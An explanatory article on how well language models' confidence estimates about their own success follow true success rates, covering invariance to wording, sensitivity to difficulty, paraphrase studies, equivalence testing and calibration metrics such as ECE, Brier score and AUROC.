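# Invariance and sensitivity in an AI system's beliefs about its own abilities

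## What a self-assessment is and what it should follow

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Most models pick partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Researchers measure a model's success rate on a single question by repeated sampling, which means running the same prompt many times and counting the right answers.

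A self-assessment is the system's estimate, as a probability, that it will succeed or has succeeded at a given task. Software can use that number to decide whether to pass a question to a stronger model, search the web, ask a person or decline the task. For this to work, the estimate has to stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes (invariance) and has to change when the task becomes easier or harder for that system (sensitivity). Both properties are defined in terms of how often the system actually succeeds.

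### The success probability

The success probability s(x, t) is the share of attempts that the system gets right when it repeatedly tries task x with task wording t (the text that sets the task), starting fresh each time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call this quantity "expected accuracy" and define it as the limit over infinitely many sampled answers. They estimated it from 100 answers per question, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way when s is near one half, and less when s is near 0 or 1.

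A probability of success means little unless the tools, the reasoning budget (how much working the model may write out before it answers) and the number of attempts stay fixed. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time on one try will solve it at least once in five independent tries about 83% of the time, so the right answer to "How likely are you to solve this?" depends on how many tries count. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, matters too. When Yang and colleagues cut it to a quarter of the recommended value in three open models, average accuracy on a set of trivia questions changed by at most one percentage point, but accuracy on single questions typically changed by ten to fourteen points, some of which is sampling noise.

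A high s does not require knowledge. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite (non-prime) whole number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so a self-assessment of 75% would be correct regardless of what it has learned about primes.

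### One requirement behind both properties

Some further text has to draw the estimate out of the model. Call this the confidence question, e, and write b(x, t, e) for the self-assessment that comes back. The requirement is

b(x, t, e) = s(x, t).

Notice that e appears only on the left. Replace it with another confidence question e′ and the right-hand side stays where it was, so

b(x, t, e′) − b(x, t, e) = 0.

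Now keep e and replace the task wording t with t′:

b(x, t′, e) − b(x, t, e) = s(x, t′) − s(x, t).

If the new wording doesn't affect the probability of success, b should stay the same. If it raises that probability by 20 points, b should rise by 20. The same holds when one task is swapped for another. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models to be consistent across related inputs, describes both requirements in general terms. An invariance is a change of input that should not change the output, and an equivariance is a change of input that should produce a matching change of output.

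Kadavath and colleagues give a case where t should matter. Their 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. It should rise, because the article contains the answer. Checking whether 78% is accurate would require sampling the model's answers repeatedly with the article in the prompt.

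All this assumes that the confidence question is separate from the attempt. If one prompt sets the problem and also requests a rating, the request is part of t and might change the success probability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore used separate prompts for solving, for rating, and for doing both. The effect may be small in practice, since *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with and without the request on eight tasks and found accuracy unchanged. However, attitude cues in the prompt raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its relationship to their internal probabilities.

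The two difference equations are slightly weaker than the requirement they came from. An estimator that is 15 points too high on every task satisfies both, at least while s stays below 85%, so someone still has to check the overall level of its estimates.

### Why the two properties need separate tests

Although both properties follow from one equation, the average distance between b and s is not enough to assess them. Every real estimator errs, and quite different errors can produce the same average.

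Suppose a system has a 30% chance of succeeding at one task and a 70% chance at another. One estimator of these chances always answers 50%. Another starts from the correct probability but adds 20 points when the confidence question is encouraging and subtracts 20 when it is curt. Both are always off by 20 points. Averaging the second estimator's answers over the two confidence questions gives the correct 30% and 70%, but the first estimator's average is still 50%. The first passes every test of invariance but uses no information about the task, so it needs a better source of information or training that makes it use the one it has.

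The harm differs as well. For invariance, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked for the percentage chance that the answer was correct. Moving the same answer from the user's message to the model's own message raised the percentage by 18 points on average. A company might have a model rate draft replies to customers and send those rated above 80% without anyone reading them. If a software update moved the drafts from the user's message to the model's, the company would send wrong replies that a person used to check, although neither the model nor the drafts had changed.

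To see why sensitivity matters, suppose a coding tool estimates an 85% chance of success on every job. Six in seven jobs are routine edits, which it gets right 95% of the time, and the rest are database migrations, which it gets right 25% of the time. The estimate matches its average success rate, but if the tool goes ahead whenever its estimate is above 80%, it will attempt every migration and fail at three in four of them.

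Evidence is mixed on how stable models' reported confidence is when the confidence question changes, and the design of the check matters a lot. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two equivalent instructions on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting scores. These are fairly reassuring, but a correlation does not reveal a uniform shift. Each score also came with a newly written answer, which could itself differ. A cleaner design keeps the question and original answer fixed and asks only for the confidence again, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) did with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also criticizes earlier studies for changing the prompt in ways that usually change the rated answer too.

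### Before the answer and after it

A model makes an in-advance estimate before it attempts a problem and an after-answer estimate about an answer it has already given. The prompts in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) are typical. For the in-advance estimate, the model gets only the problem and the instruction "Do not solve it at all, simply reflect on your confidence". For the after-answer estimate, it gets the problem with its answer and has to give the probability that this answer is correct.

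Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) stress in *CALIBER* that estimates made before and after an attempt are estimates of different things. Before the attempt, the target is s(x, t). Afterwards, it is the probability that this particular answer is right, given the question, the working and the answer. Say a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. The ideal estimate before each attempt is 60%. If errors were always visible, the ideal estimate after each answer would be 100% six times and 0% four times. These also average 60%, so the two ideals are consistent, but a score that rewards one will penalise the other.

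An estimate can be sensitive in two ways. Sensitivity to difficulty means that the estimate rises and falls with the probability of success, and it can be expected of estimates made before or after answering. Sensitivity to the answer means that answers with different meanings receive different estimates. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, test for this by sampling several answers to one question and comparing the confidence each receives. An estimate made before answering cannot depend on an answer that does not yet exist, so it should not be marked down for failing this test.

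Reasoning models write out long working before they reply, often hidden from the user, and could solve a short task there before giving an estimate that is meant to come in advance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore set the reasoning budget to zero when they collected in-advance estimates on single-step coding tasks. This is safer than an instruction not to solve the problem, which works only if the model complies. It also requires the attempt that defines s to run under the settings that the estimate is meant to cover.

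Attempting a question usually gives a model some information about whether it can answer correctly. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, collected estimates from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models both before and after they answered. The later estimates were better in nearly all settings, mostly by modest amounts. The gains were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can expose difficulties that the question alone does not show.

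### Ways to obtain the number

The simplest way to get a self-assessment is to ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "fairly sure". This works before or after the model answers, and it requires only text access to the model.

Token confidence uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. It can be computed only after the model has answered, and it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them, although either would be correct. Having the model choose from lettered options avoids most of this problem.

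Two further methods come from Kadavath and colleagues. For P(True), they showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability the model gave to "True". This is the model's judgement of an answer, so it normally comes after the answer. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above one half were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and clustered near 50%.

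P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate the model makes before answering. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the best prediction was the observed success rate of two thirds. They added a small output component to the model to make this prediction and trained the whole model along with it. P(IK) matched success rates very well on new trivia questions but often poorly on other kinds of task, where it was mostly too low.

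Later work more often uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from the model's internal activations without changing the model. In the five open models Kale tested, probes separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, both before and after the model answered. Probing requires access to the activations, which companies selling closed models rarely give.

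No method is best in every case. Yang and colleagues compared in-advance versions of three of them against success rates measured over 100 samples. The stated number was generally the best for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. But on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it was worse than random numbers for Qwen3-8B, which gets about 3% of those questions right. Results from 2022 also need careful reading, because Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models trained only to predict text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that further training such models to be assistants raised accuracy by about 4 points and widened the gap between token confidence and accuracy by 13 points.

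### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination can each occur without the other. A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its observed success rate, so that it solves 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. It discriminates when it gives higher confidence to the tasks it solves than to the tasks it fails.

Suppose a system solves six of ten tasks. If it rates all ten at 60%, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its ratings don't distinguish the six tasks it solved from the four it failed. If it rates the six at 99% and the four at 90%, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is bad, because it solved none of the tasks it rated 90%. The second set of ratings is easier to correct. Anyone with a record of past results can learn that a 90% rating means failure here, whereas relabelling identical ratings can't distinguish the tasks.

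Constant predictors of this kind occur in practice. Finlay and colleagues used a simplified form of an earlier method to train a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before answering. On held-out mathematics problems, its confidence differed from its accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average. But the chance that a correct answer had received higher confidence than a wrong one was 50.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

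Perfect discrimination is the wrong standard for an in-advance estimate, however. On a task with s = 60%, the right estimate is 60% before every attempt, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. Xia and colleagues simulated questions with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an estimator that gave each question exactly its success probability. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 83% of the time. No in-advance estimate could do better on those questions, but an after-answer estimate could, because it can be based on the answer itself.

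## Deciding whether a rewording is irrelevant

A rewording that keeps the meaning of a task is still relevant if it changes the system's probability of success. For example, a system might answer a question correctly in 80% of attempts but a rephrased version in only 55%, even though any reader would agree that both versions mean the same thing. A test that expected equal self-assessments would count accurate ones as errors. Researchers therefore need to measure how a rewording affects the system's performance before using it to test invariance.

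### How much paraphrases change performance

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used ARC, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. One small open model rewrote about 300 easy and 300 harder questions, and a second model answered both versions. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on the easy questions and from 0.75 to 0.69 on the harder ones. Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 0.06 and 0.07 respectively. Both models answered without random sampling, so one answer per wording showed whether the model succeeded at that setting. Part of the drop may come from bad paraphrases. The automatic checks only caught rewrites that were empty, unchanged or very short, and manual inspection found some that had added or lost information.

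Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran a much larger version, with 34 models and five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On average, models gave the same answer under all six wordings for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. A consistent answer can still be wrong, and some of the weakest models were very consistent. If a model fails under every wording, its self-assessment should be low under every wording.

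The effect also depends on the system, so a list of harmless edits drawn up for one model may not hold for another. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied three kinds of paraphrase to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest loss on each. The average of these losses was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. With typos and spacing changes, the two models lost 6.5 and 9.3 points.

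Wording matters partly because a model may have learned a fact better under one name than another. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice tests that take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. On a question about ecological relationships, a one-billion-parameter model gave the correct option, "parasite-host", a probability of about 1.5%, and the wrong option "mutualism" 2.7%. When the correct option was reworded as "parasitism", its probability rose to about 61%.

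The ParaEval method scores each answer option by the most probable of up to six wordings. It was tested on two models trained on the same English corpus, except that one model's text had been translated into Spanish and back. Under ordinary scoring, the models were 2.3 points apart on easy ARC questions and 4.4 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the next sentence. ParaEval reduced the gaps to 0.1 and 1.3 points, and the HellaSwag gap changed direction. This is good evidence that the ordinary gaps came mostly from phrasing. But ParaEval rewords only the answer options. It also measures whether a model knows a fact under some favorable wording, while a self-assessment has to predict success with the wording the system actually receives.

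Recent frontier models still have this problem on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related prompts, many with images, and ran each model six times on each prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of single attempts, but its estimated chance of getting all four prompts in a family right four times each was 92.4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%. Averaged over models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

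In one family of four prompts, the 18 models failed 78 of 108 attempts on one variant and 11 of 324 on the other three combined. The family had passed a manual check for consistent logic and unambiguous answers, so a sensible person might well have expected equal confidence on all four prompts, but equal confidence would have been badly wrong for most of the models.

Such jumps are probably rarer in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model in a panel had failed. Their variants are also looser than paraphrases, since they could change names, layout or even the correct answer as long as the logic and difficulty stayed the same.

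### Separating inconsistency from ordinary errors

Tests that require a right answer under every wording can make a stable system look inconsistent. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of success under each of eight wordings. The wording has no effect, but if the system tries each version once, it will get all eight right only 66% of the time.

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, encountered this problem with true-or-false questions about theorems. They took 50 theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics and reworded each in up to eight ways, such as turning a comparison around or replacing a term with its definition. DeepSeek V3 judged 96.4% of the statements correctly and got every version right for 82% of the theorems. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 86.0% and 50%, so the two models differed by about 10 points in accuracy but 32 points in consistency.

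To see how much of this gap could come from ordinary errors compounding, they shuffled each model's right and wrong marks across all the statements 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps a model's accuracy but breaks any link between its errors and particular theorems. The shuffled marks gave a gap of about 40 points between the models, larger than the real one, so compounding is enough to explain the difference. The real consistency scores were about nine points higher than the shuffled ones because errors bunched on certain theorems. Errors would bunch this way if some theorems were simply harder, so the bunching isn't evidence of a wording effect either.

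A better measure starts from the theorems a model gets right in their original form and counts how many it gets wrong under at least one rewording. On the 43 theorems that all the models got right at first, this flip rate ranged from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these flips could be borderline cases where a small disturbance changes the answer, so Thomas and Thomas sampled eight answers to every statement and counted a flip as systematic only if at most two of the eight were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had systematic flips on 35.4% of the theorems it originally got right, compared with 37.5% counting all flips. On the theorems with systematic flips, the rewording had lowered the probability of success. The estimate is rough because there were so few theorems (the 95% interval runs from 23% to 50%). More accurate models also tended to flip less, so the flip rate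 does not measure wording effects alone.

Studies with one attempt per wording can't make this separation when answers are partly random. Romanou and colleagues divide the variation in a model's results into differences between questions and differences between wordings of the same question. In the notation used earlier, the second part is on average

Var<sub>t</sub>[s(x, t)] + E<sub>t</sub>[s(x, t)(1 − s(x, t))],

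where the variance and the mean run over the wordings t. The first term is the effect of wording and the second is chance. A question with a success probability of one half under every wording has a first term of zero, but its second term is 0.25, the largest possible value. For this reason Romanou and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### Testing for equivalence

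The first step is to check that the rewording keeps the meaning and the correct answer. If it doesn't, the answer key may be wrong and the measured success probability is invalid. Rewordings often fail this check. Seven of the 15 FormInv paraphrases that annotators examined in one category had changed the theorem. One theorem states that a number which divides two others also divides their sum. In the paraphrase, the number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Models that correctly answered "false" were marked wrong. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 prompt families after an audit for ambiguity, wrong reference answers and variants that had altered the task.

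Thomas and Thomas also offer an easy way to find suspect paraphrases, which is to flag any that at least six of nine models get wrong after getting the original right. This rule flagged all seven bad paraphrases. But it would also flag a faithful rewording that most models find hard, like the variant that 15 of 18 models failed in Humanity's First Exam. Deleting flagged items automatically would remove some of the strongest real effects, so a person should read them first. The rule also misses any change of meaning that leaves the answer the same.

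Next, the tester samples fresh attempts under each wording, with the same model version, tools, reasoning budget and temperature. It helps to alternate between the wordings, so that an unannounced update to the model can't affect only one of them. If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, from n attempts each, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

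Say the system succeeds 62 times in 100 under the original wording and 58 times in 100 under the new one. The interval for the drop is 4 points plus or minus 14, or roughly −10 to 18. The difference is not significant by an ordinary test, but with a sample this small, that is only weak evidence that the rewording is irrelevant. The data are also compatible with a drop of 15 points, which would matter a great deal to a self-assessment.

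An equivalence test assumes that the wordings differ until the data show otherwise. The tester states a margin in advance, say 5 points, and accepts the wordings as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. (The usual version of this test uses a 90% interval, which is slightly more lenient.) The example fails because its interval extends far outside that range.

Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points takes about 740 attempts per wording. That is a minimum, because an interval that wide fits inside a 5-point margin only if the two observed rates are almost identical. If the true success probabilities are equal and near 60%, the tester needs about 2,000 attempts per wording for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, or about 500 for equivalence within 10 points. The tester needs fewer attempts when the success probabilities are near 0 or 1, because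 the results vary less.

The margin should depend on how the estimate will be used. If software uses it only to choose between "answer", "search first" and "ask a person", a change of 5 points may rarely affect the choice, and a margin of 10 could be acceptable. If a threshold is close to the system's usual success rate, a smaller margin may be worth the extra effort. The margin should be chosen before anyone sees the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be fitted to them.

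Thousands of attempts on every question will often be too expensive. Pooling many questions gives a precise average difference at lower cost, but the average can hide changes in opposite directions. If one question becomes 30 points harder and another 30 points easier, the average difference is zero and both self-assessments should have moved. A better summary for this purpose is the mean squared difference, with the part due to chance removed. For each question, the tester squares the observed difference and subtracts

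[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (n − 1).

The mean of the results over all questions estimates the mean squared change in the real success probabilities.

The correction is large when n is small. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used two paraphrases of each of 1,500 factual questions. They sampled 16 answers to each paraphrase from a Qwen model and used the share of answers that agreed as a confidence score. The scores for the two paraphrases differed by 0.163 on average. Matta and colleagues attribute this difference to sampling separately for each prompt. If the true share were one half under both paraphrases, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.14, so much of the apparent wording effect could be noise.

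### The four possible outcomes

Once the effect on performance is known, the self-assessments under the two wordings can be compared with it.

| | Self-assessment unchanged | Self-assessment changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Success probability unchanged** | Correct response | Spurious change: a failure of invariance |
| **Success probability changed** | Missed change: a failure of sensitivity | Correct only if the direction and size match |

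The wording of the confidence question can also cause spurious changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that switching between equivalent confidence questions moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A tester who looks only at meaning will record a missed change as a success, because the two questions are equivalent and the confidence is the same.

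The bottom right cell needs the most care. If a rewording lowers the success probability from 80% to 55% and the self-assessment falls from 80% to 75%, the self-assessment has moved in the right direction but by far too little. If it rises to 90%, it has moved in the wrong direction, but a test that only checks whether it changed would still pass it.

Rewordings with an inconclusive equivalence test don't belong in either row, and putting them in the top one by default would be a mistake. They can still help reveal errors in a self-assessment. In the example with 62 and 58 successes, the change from the first wording to the second lies between −18 and 10 points. A self-assessment that stays the same or falls by 10 points is compatible with this. One that rises by 30 points is very probably wrong, even though nobody knows whether the rewording was irrelevant.

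### Should equal meaning bring equal confidence?

Users will reasonably expect two questions with the same meaning to get the same confidence. Someone who sees 90%, rephrases the question and sees 50% is likely to conclude that the number is unreliable. Matta and colleagues formalize this expectation by treating confidence as a degree of belief about which answer is true. Rewording a question doesn't change the facts, so a coherent belief must assign the same probability to the same answer under both wordings.

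An after-answer estimate of a fixed answer should stay the same if the question and the answer keep their meaning, because the answer is then right under both wordings or under neither. But an in-advance estimate is about what the system will do, which can depend on the wording. In the FormInv tests, GPT-4o answered "true" when asked whether every natural number divides zero, but "false" to the equivalent question of whether zero has every natural number as a divisor. An in-advance estimate of 95% for both would look coherent but be badly wrong about the second. The unstable answer is the fault to repair, and forcing the estimates to agree would hide it from the person who needs to know.

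A developer could instead report one number for each meaning by averaging the success probability over many wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the original wording, average accuracy over paraphrases, the share of questions answered correctly under at least one paraphrase, and the share answered correctly under all of them. If a question has two paraphrases, with success probabilities of 90% and 50%, the average is 70%, the chance of at least one success in one try at each is 95%, and the chance of two successes is 45%. The average is a sensible basis for choosing a model when nobody knows how customers will phrase their questions, but for deciding whether to rely on the next answer, it is 20 points too low under the first wording and 20 points too high under the second.

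Repairing the ability itself would satisfy both sides. For instance, the system could reword each question in several ways, answer all the versions and return the most common answer. The success probability would then have to be measured again for the whole procedure, including the rewording and the vote. If the procedure passes the equivalence test, users can have equal confidence for equal meaning without losing accuracy in the estimates. Voting won't help where the system gives the same wrong answer under most wordings, and an accurate self-assessment will still be low there.

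## Choosing metrics that one property alone cannot satisfy

Each of the usual metrics for self-assessments can give a top score to an estimator with a serious fault, so a tester has to know which faults each metric misses. Developers' reports offer little guidance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none of them.

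A small example shows how the metrics disagree. A system has four tasks, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Each task comes in three wordings that make no difference to the success probability. Three estimators rate every task in every wording:

| Success probability | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.65 |
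| 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.55 |

A always gives the average success rate. B's estimates are right on average but shift by 10 points with the wording. C's estimates don't change with the wording and put the tasks in the right order, but they span only 15 points while the true probabilities span 80. If software attempts every task rated above 0.5, it will attempt all four using A's or C's estimates, including the one that fails nine times in ten. Using B's estimates, it will attempt only the first two, whatever the wording. B is clearly the best of the three for this purpose, even though its estimates are not invariant.

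### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts attempts into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of successes:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / N) |acc<sub>m</sub> − conf<sub>m</sub>|

Here n<sub>m</sub> is the number of attempts in bin m, N is the total, acc<sub>m</sub> is the share of successes in the bin and conf<sub>m</sub> is its average confidence. A gets the best possible score, zero, because all its estimates fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the success rate are both 52.5%. With a separate bin for each distinct value, B's ECE is 0.05. ECE therefore ranks A above B, even though A's estimates contain no information about individual tasks. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a calibration method for classifiers, warns of the same problem. In its experiments, a rival method that came second on the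 other metrics was among the worst on ECE.

Even B's 0.05 understates its error. B gives 0.8 once to the task with a success probability of 0.9 and once to the task with 0.7. The two errors cancel inside the bin, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Without this cancellation, the average gap would be 0.067.

Grouping loss is the error that remains when tasks with different success probabilities get the same confidence, and it can be large in practice. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked the open model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Confidence was close to accuracy overall. When they split the results by nationality, the match was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese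 people. Estimator A is the extreme case because all of its error is grouping loss.

Cancellation can also hide an effect of wording. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French inputs and on lightly edited versions of them. Overall ECE changed only slightly, but in some of the lower confidence bins, accuracy at the same confidence differed noticeably between versions. Equal ECE under two wordings is therefore poor evidence that the estimates are equally good under both.

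The choice of bins also affects ECE. With two bins, split slightly above 0.5, B's ECE falls from 0.05 to 0 and C's falls from 0.225 to 0.10. Narrow bins can inflate ECE, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and observed success. A bin of 25 attempts with a true success rate of one half will show an average gap of about 8 percentage points even if the confidence is exactly right. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed ECE without bins. This makes results easier to compare, but a constant predictor set to the overall success rate still does very well on it.

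### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (b − y)², where b is the estimate and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. If the true success probability is s, the estimate costs (1 − b)² with probability s and b² with probability 1 − s, so the expected score is

s(1 − b)² + (1 − s)b² = (b − s)² + s(1 − s).

The last term is the same for every estimate, so the expected score is lowest only when b = s. A metric with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. ECE lacks this property, but the logarithmic score has it. The logarithmic score is −ln b after a success and −ln(1 − b) after a failure, so one failure at a stated confidence of 100% makes it infinite. Models do state 100%, so the Brier score is usually more practical. Either score can also serve as a training loss.

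In the example, the expected scores are 0.249 for A, 0.164 for B and 0.229 for C, which correctly ranks B best and A worst. No estimator that forecasts in advance can expect to score below 0.1575 on these tasks, because that is the average of s(1 − s), the part of the score that comes from chance. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) points out that a perfect model need not score zero, because a zero score requires forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% that all come true.

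Weather forecasters have long split the Brier score into three parts. Let w<sub>k</sub> be the share of attempts that received the estimate b<sub>k</sub>, p<sub>k</sub> their success rate and p̄ the overall success rate. Then

Brier = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>(b<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>)² − Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>(p<sub>k</sub> − p̄)² + p̄(1 − p̄).

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite its name. The second, resolution, measures how far success rates differ between groups with different estimates. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the tasks. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that strictly proper scores in general can be split this way.

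The split shows what is wrong with each estimator. A has a reliability term of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its score is just the uncertainty of the tasks. B has a reliability term of 0.005 and a resolution of 0.090. C has the highest resolution, 0.092, because each of its four values belongs to exactly one task, but its reliability term of 0.071 cancels most of that. Relabeling the four values would fix C. Resolution shouldn't be reported alone, though, because swapping the labels doesn't affect it. An estimator that gave 0.1 to the easiest task and 0.9 to the hardest could still have full resolution.

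*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows how much harm can result from using the reliability term as the only criterion. An earlier study had recommended a recalibration method for image classifiers because it gave the lowest calibration error. Resin applied the split to the same predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, the method cut the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, by an average of 86% across seven classifiers. But it also reduced resolution, more than doubled the Brier score and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0%. Recalibrating a system's self-assessments need not change its answers, as recalibrating an image classifier can, but it can reduce resolution in the same way.

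The Brier score can also favor a useless estimator, the constant predictor, on a test where nearly everything succeeds or nearly everything fails. By Hoessly's formula, a predictor that always gives the average success rate p̄ scores p̄ − p̄². At a success rate of 90% or 10%, that is 0.09, which looks much better than B's 0.164 on a more varied set of tasks. Brier scores should be compared only on the same attempts and reported alongside the constant predictor's score. A convenient way to combine the two is to report the percentage by which an estimator reduces the constant predictor's score. The reduction is 0% for A, 8% for C and 34% for B, and the most that any estimator predicting before the attempt could achieve here is 37%.

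An informative estimator can also score worse than a constant one. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast has a resolution larger than its reliability term. C only just meets this condition. Adding 10 points to each of its estimates would raise its Brier score to 0.259, worse than A's, although C would still rank the four tasks perfectly.

The Brier score may improve solely because the overall level of confidence is better. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) studied in-advance confidence on medical cases where the model saw different parts of the patient's record. For the model Kimi K2.6 on one set of emergency admissions, a simple rescaling of its untrained confidence cut the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124. The rescaling made confidence much better calibrated but left the ranking of cases unchanged, and a measure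 of how well changes in confidence followed changes in success fell slightly, from 0.320 to 0.296.

A different split makes the penalty for constant estimates explicit. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, writes the Brier score as

(σ<sub>b</sub> − σ<sub>y</sub>)² + 2(σ<sub>b</sub>σ<sub>y</sub> − σ<sub>by</sub>) + (μ<sub>b</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)²,

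where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the estimates and the outcomes, and σ<sub>by</sub> is their covariance. For a constant at the right level, the whole score comes from the first term, a mismatch in variation. The formula needs care with in-advance estimates, because it treats outcomes as the thing to match. Success probabilities vary less than outcomes do. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfect in-advance estimator still has a first term of about 0.045, and an attempt to remove it would make the estimates too extreme.

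### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as one half. A constant predictor such as A gets 0.5, so it fails this test.

C has an AUROC of 0.838, the same as the true probabilities, and B has 0.836. B scores lower because it gives 0.8 to both the 0.9 task in one wording and the 0.7 task in another. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. An estimator that divided every true probability by 100 would have the highest AUROC an in-advance estimate can reach, but its confidence would never exceed 1%. Its estimates would be useless with a fixed threshold and would barely change with difficulty.

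AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a test is half easy questions with s = 0.9 and half hard ones with s = 0.1. An estimator that only recognizes which half a question came from has an AUROC of 0.90. If the halves are two well-known benchmarks, it might recognize them by their formatting. Calculating AUROC within each benchmark as well as overall will reveal this, because the estimator's AUROC within each half is 0.5.

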